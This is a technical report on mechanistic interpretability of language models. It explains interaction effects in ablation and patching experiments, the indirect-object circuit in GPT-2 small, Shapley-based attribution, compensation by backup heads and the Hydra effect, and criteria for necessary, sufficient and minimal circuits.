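The cross-interaction is 6 − 5 − 4 = −3 for $2A + B + 3AB$, −1 for the AND gate and +1 for the OR gate. Each has the opposite sign from the interaction calculated earlier. When $B$ is removed, $A$ contributes only its restoration effect, so the cross-interaction is restoration minus removal, whereas the single-component interaction is removal minus restoration. Readers who compare signs across papers, or within this report, need to check which definition applies.

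The reversal is exact only when the two components make up the whole difference between the runs and neither feeds into the other. In the imaginary landmark model, restoring either the MLP or the attention layer restores the whole answer, and removing either one destroys it, so each has a single-component interaction of zero. Removing both has no larger effect than removing one, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

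Groups of three add further interaction terms. If the score is 1 only when $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all present, removing any one of them lowers the score by 1, each of the three pairs has a cross-interaction of −1, and the triple has a cross-interaction of +1. The joint effect of removing all three is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million groups of two or more, so nobody can measure every term.

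Running both single-component tests doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the model answers correctly if it has $C$ and at least one of $A$ and $B$. Restoring $A$ alone does nothing because $C$ is missing, and removing $A$ alone does nothing because $B$ is still there. Both effects and the interaction are zero, even though $A$ and $C$ together are enough for a correct answer. Only an experiment that changes two components together would reveal this.

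Vaidyanathan and colleagues found overlap of this kind between MLPs in GPT-2 small. The prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 obtained by adding the separate effects, so scoring the MLPs separately understated their combined effect.

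### Interactions in the indirect-object circuit

The most detailed measurements come from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each comparison prompt, and scored the answers by logit difference. The table gives average effects for some heads, with their ranks among all 144 heads in brackets.

| Head | Group | Restoration effect | Interaction | Removal effect |
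|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring head 9.9 has a larger effect than restoring any other head, but removing it reduces performance by only 0.294, partly because other heads compensate. Removing head 9.6 even improves the answer.

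Heads 8.6, 5.5 and 4.11 show the opposite pattern. They deal with the repeated name, but no name repeats in the comparison prompt, so most of what they work with is missing when researchers restore one of them there. Even if the restored head makes the name movers attend to the right position, they will copy one of that prompt's three unrelated names, which hardly affects a score based on "Mary" and "John".

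The restoration effects behind these averages vary a lot across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

Adding the separate removal effects of the 26 heads gives 5.66, while removing all of them together costs 4.75. The cross-interactions within the circuit therefore come to −0.91. Starting from restoration effects, the same joint effect breaks down as

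$$4.75 \approx \underbrace{3.51}_{\text{restoration effects}} + \underbrace{2.15}_{\text{single-head interactions}} + \underbrace{(-0.91)}_{\text{cross-interactions}}$$

The last number is small because much larger ones cancel. The S-inhibition heads form 36 pairs with the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, and the cross-interaction is negative in every pair, totaling about −3.49. This fits a chain in which the S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads detected, because breaking one link makes the others less useful. The S-inhibition heads also form eight pairs with the negative name movers, and these cross-interactions are all positive, totaling about 2.62. For example, without S-inhibition head 8.6, negative name mover 10.7 lowers the score by 0.62 instead of 1.25.

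The earlier heads and the negative name movers all have positive interactions when scored one at a time. Only the pairwise measurements show that the earlier heads support the S-inhibition heads, while the negative name movers do harm that depends on the S-inhibition heads.

Removing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by removing only the 26 circuit heads. The drop is smaller with all heads removed in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the result.

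This happens because the other 118 heads change from helpful to harmful when the circuit is removed. Removing them lowers the score by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already gone, because without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 gives the joint effect, apart from rounding. As shares of the joint effect, the circuit would account for 129% and the other heads for 39%.

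### Shares that are forced to add up

A researcher who needs a breakdown without a remainder can always get one by adopting a rule that assigns the interaction to someone. For $Y = 2A + B + 3AB$, common rules give these shares of the total of 6:

| Rule | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect of A plus pure direct effect through B | 5 | 1 |
| Restore B, then A | 5 | 1 |
| Restore A, then B | 2 | 4 |
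| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Ban and colleagues use the two-part breakdown in the top row. Only its removal effect includes the interaction, so $A$ gets all 3 units of the interaction. Restoring $B$ first and then $A$ gives the same result, so this breakdown also involves a choice of order. The 5 units are what the model would lose without $A$, not what $A$ can supply alone.

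Ban and colleagues apply this rule to each neuron separately, pairing each neuron's removal effect with its own direct effect, so the rule does not divide a total among many components. In one DeBERTa model, a single neuron had a removal effect of 0.67 against an average total effect of 0.86. The other neurons' removal effects can still add up to more than the remaining 0.19, because they may include some of the same interactions.

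Restoring components one after another does divide a total among any number of them. Each component receives the change in score at the moment when the researcher adds it, and the intermediate scores cancel:

$$Y_n - Y_0 = (Y_1 - Y_0) + (Y_2 - Y_1) + \dots + (Y_n - Y_{n-1})$$

where $Y_k$ is the score with the first $k$ components restored. If the $n$ components carry the whole difference between the prompts, the sum is the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* constructs ordered effects like these for a treatment that acts through two intermediate variables. Its sum changes the direct route first, then the route through one variable, the route through the other, and finally the route through both. The paper also notes that effects measured from the same untreated baseline generally don't add up to the total. Dividing each by their sum therefore does not give its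 share of the total effect, and the same caution applies to the relative importance that Stolfo and colleagues calculated for MLPs.

Each number in an ordered sum is a real effect under stated conditions, but the order determines which component is credited with the interaction. The component restored last is credited with the whole effect at an AND gate, and the one restored first is credited with it at an OR gate. In the landmark model, whichever of the MLP and the attention layer is restored first gets all the credit for the city. Restoring components in layer order tends to favour the component where information first appears over the one that delivers it.

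Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, remove the dependence on a single order by averaging over all of them. If $v(S)$ is the score gained by restoring the set $S$ of components, component $i$ out of $n$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two components, each receives the average of its restoration and removal effects, which includes half of the interaction. In the example, $A$ receives 2 + 1.5 and $B$ receives 1 + 1.5.

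Equal division sounds fair, but it hides how the components work together. Consider three scores with a total of 1:

| Score | Interaction | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $AB$ (both needed) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $A + B - AB$ (either is enough) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(A + B)/2$ (each adds half) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The top and middle rows have identical Shapley values, but disabling the behaviour requires removing only one component in the top row and both in the middle row. Shapley values also depend on what counts as one component. If $B$ consists of two parts and the behaviour requires both parts and $A$, scoring the parts separately reduces the share of $A$ from one half to one third, although the network is unchanged.

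Exact Shapley values are practical to compute only for small groups. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to divide a head's importance among its query, key and value inputs, which requires only eight combinations of clean and comparison inputs. TinyLlama has 704 heads, so *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation to estimate each head's Shapley value on 500 school mathematics problems. It finds the most important heads in layers 8 to 16. A pairwise approximation can miss an effect entirely when three components are all necessary for it. Restoring one or two of them does nothing, so every measured term is zero even though the three together produce the entire effect.

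*Slaying the Hydra* also averages over sets of components, but it aims to rank attention heads and select small circuits, so its scores do not have to add up to the total effect. Training the ranking on sets that started large and gradually shrank produced better circuits than training it on single heads.

### The case for reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and reporting it alongside the other effects, because each way they considered of eliminating it hides some of the heads. Ranking heads by restoration effect leaves the interaction out but puts eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads outside the top 26. Ranking by removal effect includes all nine, but four backup heads that behave like name movers fall from ranks between 4 and 12 to ranks between 15 and 128. Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction,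 but with swapped names the induction heads drop out of the removal ranking too.

*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) uses medical examples to distinguish interaction from a pure indirect effect. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In the paper's simplified example, the inflammation heals when the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the effect is entirely due to interaction between the two. High doses of radiation can cause infertility through lasting damage to the reproductive organs. This is a pure indirect effect, because the damage still causes infertility after the exposure ends. A doctor who knows which case applies can tell whether stopping the exposure can still help once the damage has begun.

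In a language model, a large interaction indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components. A researcher can then test the relevant groups together instead of trusting a ranking of single heads. The interaction's sign hints at where to look, since name movers and S-inhibition heads have opposite signs in GPT-2. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret those signs because Wang and colleagues had already identified the groups through other experiments, including removing heads in combination. In a model whose functions are spread across more components, one interaction value may mix several relationships.

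Whether separate contributions add up also depends on the scale of the score. Two neurons that each multiply the he-to-she ratio by ten interact strongly under the proportional score of Vig and colleagues, but not at all on a logarithmic scale.

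## When later layers compensate for a removed component

In the indirect-object task, removing name mover 9.9 reduced performance far less than its restoration effect would suggest, partly because later heads change their contributions when its output is missing. An ablation measures the drop that remains after those changes, so a component that contributes much of the answer on an ordinary run can look unimportant.

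### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues discovered this while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of the three they had found with averages, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching in the ablated model and found other heads that now had direct effects on the logits. The eight strongest are the backup name movers.

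Before the ablation, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show how much measuring these heads separately understates their combined effect. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect with the name movers present and with them removed, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best scores they computed from the intact model alone.

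### The Hydra effect in a model with 7 billion parameters

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For most prompts and layers, the effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the removal may also disrupt later layers that read the removed layer's output.

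To find out why, they compared the contributions of all layers before and after each ablation.

1. Run the prompt and record every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token, with the normalisation scale frozen.
2. Replace one attention or MLP output at the last position with its value from another prompt, and let the later layers recompute.
3. Record all the direct effects again.
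4. Repeat with values from 15 other prompts in total and average the results, because single replacements give noisy results.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its severed heads.

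They define the compensatory effect of an ablation as the sum of the changes in direct effect over all later layers:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{l\ \text{later}} \big(\mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{after ablation}} - \mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{ordinary}}\big)$$

Each attention layer and each MLP has its own term. Suppose an attention layer contributes 3 to the answer's logit:

| Contribution to the answer's logit | Ordinary run | After ablation | Change |
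|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.7 | +1.2 |
| Late MLP | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Everything else | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The compensatory effect is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the logit falls by only 1. With the scale frozen, the compensatory effect equals the ablation's indirect effect, because every change in the logit comes through some layer's direct contribution.

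### Doing more or suppressing less

The later attention layer and the late MLP both reduce the loss in this example, but in different ways. The attention layer adds more to the answer, which is self-repair in the narrow sense. The MLP subtracts less from it, which is reduced erasure. (Many papers use "self-repair" for both.)

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy functions. A prompt supplies a number $u$, a component normally outputs $x = u$, and a later component $f$ adds its own output to give $y = x + f(x, u)$. Ablation sets $x$ to 0.

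$$f_{\text{erasure}} = -x \qquad\qquad f_{\text{self-repair}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

| With $u = 3$ | Ordinary run | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Ablating the component has no total effect under either erasure or self-repair. In erasure, the component's contribution does not reach the output even on the ordinary run, whereas in self-repair it does, and something else replaces it after the ablation. Checking whether the later component's contribution is negative on the ordinary run distinguishes the two cases.

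For each ablated attention layer, McGrath and colleagues plotted the direct effect against the compensatory effect on every prompt and fitted a straight line. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so ablations there still lowered the logit on average. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how consistent compensation was across prompts, not how much of the logit it restored. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would explain 100% of the variance.

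The kind of compensation also changed with depth. After ablations in earlier layers, later attention layers contributed more of the compensation. At layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLPs that erased less. The 92% figure therefore comes from a layer where attention compensated little, even though people often cite it as evidence for the Hydra effect.

### Sources of the compensation

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied the removal of single attention heads. The paper tested several families of models on ordinary text, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 counts as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied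 widely from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head that supported the right answer improved the prediction.

Some heads in the very last layer also cost less than their direct effect. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP run side by side, so no other component reads the output of a last-layer head. Only the final normalisation can respond. If $S$ is the number it divides by on the ordinary run and $S'$ the number after the ablation, the logit changes by

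$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, which reduces the normalization divisor. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, $S/S'$, is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale has restored more than a third of the loss.

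Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They looked only at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and limited the share for each token to between 0% and 100%. They advise against treating the figure as precise. In their summary, they describe it as possibly 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and self-repair restores 0.6, including 0.3 from normalisation, then normalisation restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

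They also traced reduced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP often restored at least a tenth of a removed head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

Attention heads can erase too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain the behavior of head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which helps the model predict "war". In the indirect-object task, the name movers raise the score of "Mary" and head 10.7 partly reverses the increase. When the name movers are removed, the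 head has less to suppress, so it lowers that score less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to the two negative name movers.

The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to the names when they receive the name movers' output, so when it is missing they attend to the names more and copy them more. They do not seem to respond to the part of that output that directly raises the score of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed this part from the change that the backup heads received, most of them compensated about as much as before. It is still unknown what they do respond to.

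Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put these sources into one account of the logit difference:

$$\text{loss} = \text{direct contribution removed} - \text{suppression released} - \text{backup response} - \text{normalisation}$$

The backup response here is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, so it can include reduced erasure by MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name triggered 0.97 units of compensation. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 units, the backup response for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14.

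They then tested whether the responding heads cause the compensation by holding those heads' outputs at their ordinary values after the ablation. The table gives losses in logit difference for the smallest and largest of six Pythia models.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with all heads free to respond | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
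| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

The small model improved slightly when these heads were removed, but it lost nearly all of their direct contribution when its backup and suppression heads were held fixed. The large model lost more than two thirds of the contribution even when no heads were held fixed. The models in between showed a less clear pattern. Pythia-2.8B lost about twice the direct contribution when both groups were held fixed, which can happen because later components also read the outputs of the held heads. All these results come from templated indirect-object prompts, so they do not contradict the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found on facts in a model of intermediate size.

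### A switch or a proportional response

In the toy function for self-repair, the later component acts as a switch that outputs 0 until $x$ differs from $u$. The linear function $f = u - x$ gives the same results in both runs of the table. With $u = 3$, it outputs 0 when $x$ is 3 and 3 when $x$ is 0. The two functions differ when $x$ is between 0 and 3. At $x = 1.5$, the switch outputs 3 and the line outputs 1.5. An ordinary ablation never tests these intermediate values.

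Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did test them. Four instruction-tuned models had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their value on a statement towards their value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict. They call each step a dose, $\lambda$, which is 1 at the ordinary value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the right verdict approximately followed a line:

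$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component contributes more as the original signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions in the models' weights, chosen for their association with words about truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two other doses, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

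Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation occurs because components that oppose the answer in the ordinary model stop opposing it when the signal is removed. The lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task, but they do not show that every compensating component normally opposes the answer. A component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes nothing at the ordinary dose and 2 when the signal is gone, so it is a dormant backup even though it lies exactly on a line. Ahmad and colleagues also found that some of the directions were inert on ordinary runs while others opposed the verdict.

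Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. Much of the difference is probably due to the interventions, because removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while giving a neuron its value from the opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

### Normal operation or by-product

It is unclear why a model would compensate for damage that it never suffers in use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. Chinchilla shows the effect despite being trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it might still strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, than in GPT-2, but the models differ in other ways too.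 McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would make robustness useful during training.

A simpler explanation is that the model has no repair mechanism, and compensation is a side effect of ablation disturbing computations that serve other purposes. Normalisation is the clearest example, since it rescales whatever remains regardless of which component is missing. Copy suppression also fits this explanation, because it improves predictions on ordinary text by reducing overconfident copying and automatically weakens when there is less copying to suppress.

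The backup heads are harder to dismiss as an artefact, because they sometimes copy names on ordinary text with nothing removed. Rushing and Nanda explain this with the iterative inference hypothesis, that each layer reduces the error in a prediction begun by earlier layers. A later head would then copy the name if it is still missing from the residual stream, and do little if an earlier head has already written it. As evidence, they report that the backup heads copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and that the direct effect of one head in GPT-2 medium shrank when they added the head's own output to its input. But they note that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can describe only part of the network.

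Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups react to any disturbance by removing 16 sets of three heads that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. After these removals, their method ranked a backup above another head only 40% of the time, worse than chance, which suggests that the backups do not react to every disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

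These controls support the view that backup heads respond to specific information that the name movers write on every ordinary run, so the ablation exposes a sensitivity the model already has. The Pythia comparison can also be explained without a dedicated repair mechanism. Suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 on ordinary runs of the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model had less suppression to release when Gupta and colleagues removed the heads that supply the name.

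## Which parts are necessary, and which are sufficient

GPT-2 small still picks the right name after researchers remove its three name mover heads, because other heads make up for most of the loss. The name movers are therefore necessary if the other heads keep doing what they normally do, but not if those heads can adjust to the removal. Claims that a component "matters" often leave unclear whether other components can adjust, and whether the claim is about one component or a set.

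### Four different claims

1. Necessary with backups held: removing the part destroys the answer while every possible backup keeps its ordinary value.
2. Necessary with backups free: removing the part destroys the answer even though the rest of the model can respond.
3. Sufficient: a set of parts produces the answer while everything outside the set has its comparison value.
4. Minimal: a sufficient set stops being sufficient if it loses any one member.

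Suppose three attention heads, A, B and C, feed a later component. That component gives the right answer if it receives A's normal output together with B's or C's.

| Heads with their normal output | Answer |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | right |
| A and B | right |
| A and C | right |
| B and C | wrong |
| A only | wrong |

Only A is necessary. The model can lose B or C, but not both. The circuits {A, B} and {A, C} are each sufficient and minimal. B is therefore necessary within {A, B}, but the model can still produce its answer without B by using C. Someone who finds only {A, B} could wrongly conclude that B is necessary for the model's answer.

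In this example, holding the backups fixed or letting them respond makes no difference, because B and C are always active. Now suppose C takes over only when B's output is missing. Removing B then destroys the answer if the experimenter keeps C silent, but not if C can respond. Gupta and colleagues saw this difference in Pythia-410M, where removing the heads that supplied the name did harm only when they held the backup and suppression heads fixed.

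### What removal and restoration can show

Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for the model's answer, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient to recover that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. In the example, removing one head at a time identifies A but misses B and C. Restoring one head at a time identifies none of them, because no single head is sufficient.

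Restoration is also an easier test of sufficiency to pass than running a set of components by itself, because a restored component's clean output already reflects the computation of the components upstream of it. The two tests can therefore identify sets of different sizes. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", restoring the paths from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough. Running the circuit by itself, with comparison values on every path outside it, also requires the path from the head to the neuron to stay clean.

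A restoration test also leaves in place whatever the two prompts share. If A has the same activation on both, restoring B alone recovers the answer, even though B could not produce it without A.

Some sufficiency results would hold for any transformer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn to label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar" from examples in the prompt. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt changed the preferred answer. They then copied the attention keys and values at the label tokens, in every layer, from the swapped prompt into the original run. In Qwen3-4B this reproduced the whole effect, a change of 7.18 in log probability. They point out that this was guaranteed, because the two prompts are identical everywhere else. Copying only the values, and only in layers 21 to 29, still reproduced 86% of the effect,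 which is informative because the architecture does not guarantee it.

### Overdetermination and preemption

The philosopher David Lewis held that event B depends causally on event A if B would have happened with A and would not have happened without it. Ablation experiments apply the same test to model components. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that these experiments therefore share the test's known weaknesses.

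One of these appears when Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and each rock is enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by Lewis's test the shattering depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The term standardly refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to, according to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017). Heads B and C fit this description.

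In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and is the only one that breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

When a backup component would take over for an active one, Mueller expects single ablations to find the active component and miss only the backup. Under perfect preemption they would miss both, just as removing Suzy's throw changes nothing if Billy's rock would break the bottle anyway. Single ablations can find the active component in a language model because the backup usually compensates only partly.

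Measurements in GPT-2 small suggest that the label "backup name mover" covers two kinds of head. A true backup should matter more once the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this for head 10.2, whose removal effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and for head 11.2, whose effect rose from −0.36 (it had been hurting the answer) to 0.24. But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four that most resemble name movers, had almost the same effect in both conditions, so they seem to contribute alongside the name movers all the time.

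Preemption is well documented in language models, but in 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. The effects of components that promote the same answer usually add up, so each component has some measurable effect. Wang and colleagues also think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules, but they find redundancy more plausible on a narrow set of prompts. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help predict country names. On questions that contain both kinds of term, either neuron might seem unnecessary, although each would be needed on other questions.

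To catch redundant causes, Mueller recommends counting a component if removing it harms the behaviour or if inserting it produces the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* also combines the two tests and uses them to sort connections into AND gates, OR gates and plain additions. This works when each gate feeds the output directly, but it would still miss B and C in the three-head example, where the OR gate feeds into an AND gate.

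A second weakness of Lewis's test is that A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, a component can be necessary for what a later component does without being necessary for the model's answer.

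Mueller shows the practical consequence in Pythia-70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. Earlier work had found a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but had found no inputs to it. Mueller repeated the search, scoring by the feature's activation instead of the logit difference, and found layer 0 features for particular numbers, layer 1 features for sequences of numbers and layer 2 features for increasing sequences.

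### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the circuit $C$ works normally and everything outside it is ablated, let $M$ be the whole model, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit without the components in $K$.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{faithful:}\quad & |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}\\
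\text{complete:}\quad & |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C\\
\text{minimal:}\quad & \text{for every } v \in C \text{ there is some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ for which}\\
& |F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))| \text{ is large}
\end{aligned}$$

A circuit is complete only if removing the same components from it and from the full model affects both in the same way. The circuit {A, B} is incomplete because removing B makes it give the wrong answer, while the full model can still use C to answer correctly.

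Minimality in this sense requires only that each member matters after something else is removed. C meets this requirement because it becomes essential once B is removed, so {A, B, C} counts as minimal. Mueller and colleagues note in their survey that other studies use "minimality" to mean having the fewest components that achieve high faithfulness, and by that standard {A, B, C} is too large.

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Each member matters after some removal | Sufficient, and no member can go | Removing the circuit destroys the answer |
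|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | no | no | no | no | yes |
| {A, B} | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, B, C} | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The last column shows a completeness test that some later studies use. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) criticises how patching studies measure Wang's criteria in practice, and scores completeness by how well the rest of the model does the task once the circuit is removed. This takes less compute because it avoids a search over every possible $K$. But all three circuits in the table pass, including {A, B}, which leaves out C, and {A}, which cannot produce the answer.

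The circuit for the indirect-object task does well on faithfulness, with a logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56. The completeness results were mixed. Removing a random set of heads $K$, or a whole group of heads, from both the circuit and the model left only a small difference between them. But a greedy search for the worst $K$ found a set whose removal left a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the model's full preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of the sets that the search found.

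"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it would have been preferred on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

Many search programs start with the whole model and remove components one at a time as long as the circuit stays faithful. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined what kind of minimality this guarantees. Their example is a network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that should output $x_2$. It combines its parts by exclusive-or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One part outputs $x_2$ and two others both output $x_1$, and together they give

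$$x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1 = x_2$$

Removing any one of the three parts gives the wrong function, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves $x_2$, which is the right function. A search that tries removing one part at a time would therefore keep all three, even though $x_2$ alone is enough.

Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under this condition, greedy removal ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. The model may still contain a smaller sufficient circuit.

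Trained language models do not reliably behave this way. In GPT-2 small, once the 26 circuit heads are removed, performance is worse with the other 118 heads intact than with those removed too. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that push against the most recent label, and removing them nearly tripled the margin in favour of the correct label.

When faithfulness is monotonic, removing groups of components also gives a lower limit on the size of a sufficient circuit. In the three-head example, the smallest sets whose removal destroys the answer are {A} and {B, C}. Any sufficient circuit must contain at least one member of each, and the smallest sets that do are {A, B} and {A, C}. Hadad and colleagues proved that this method works in general and applied it to small image classifiers. They calculated a lower limit from destructive sets of up to three components, and some of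 the circuits they found by greedy search were exactly that size.

### Minimal paths in factual recall

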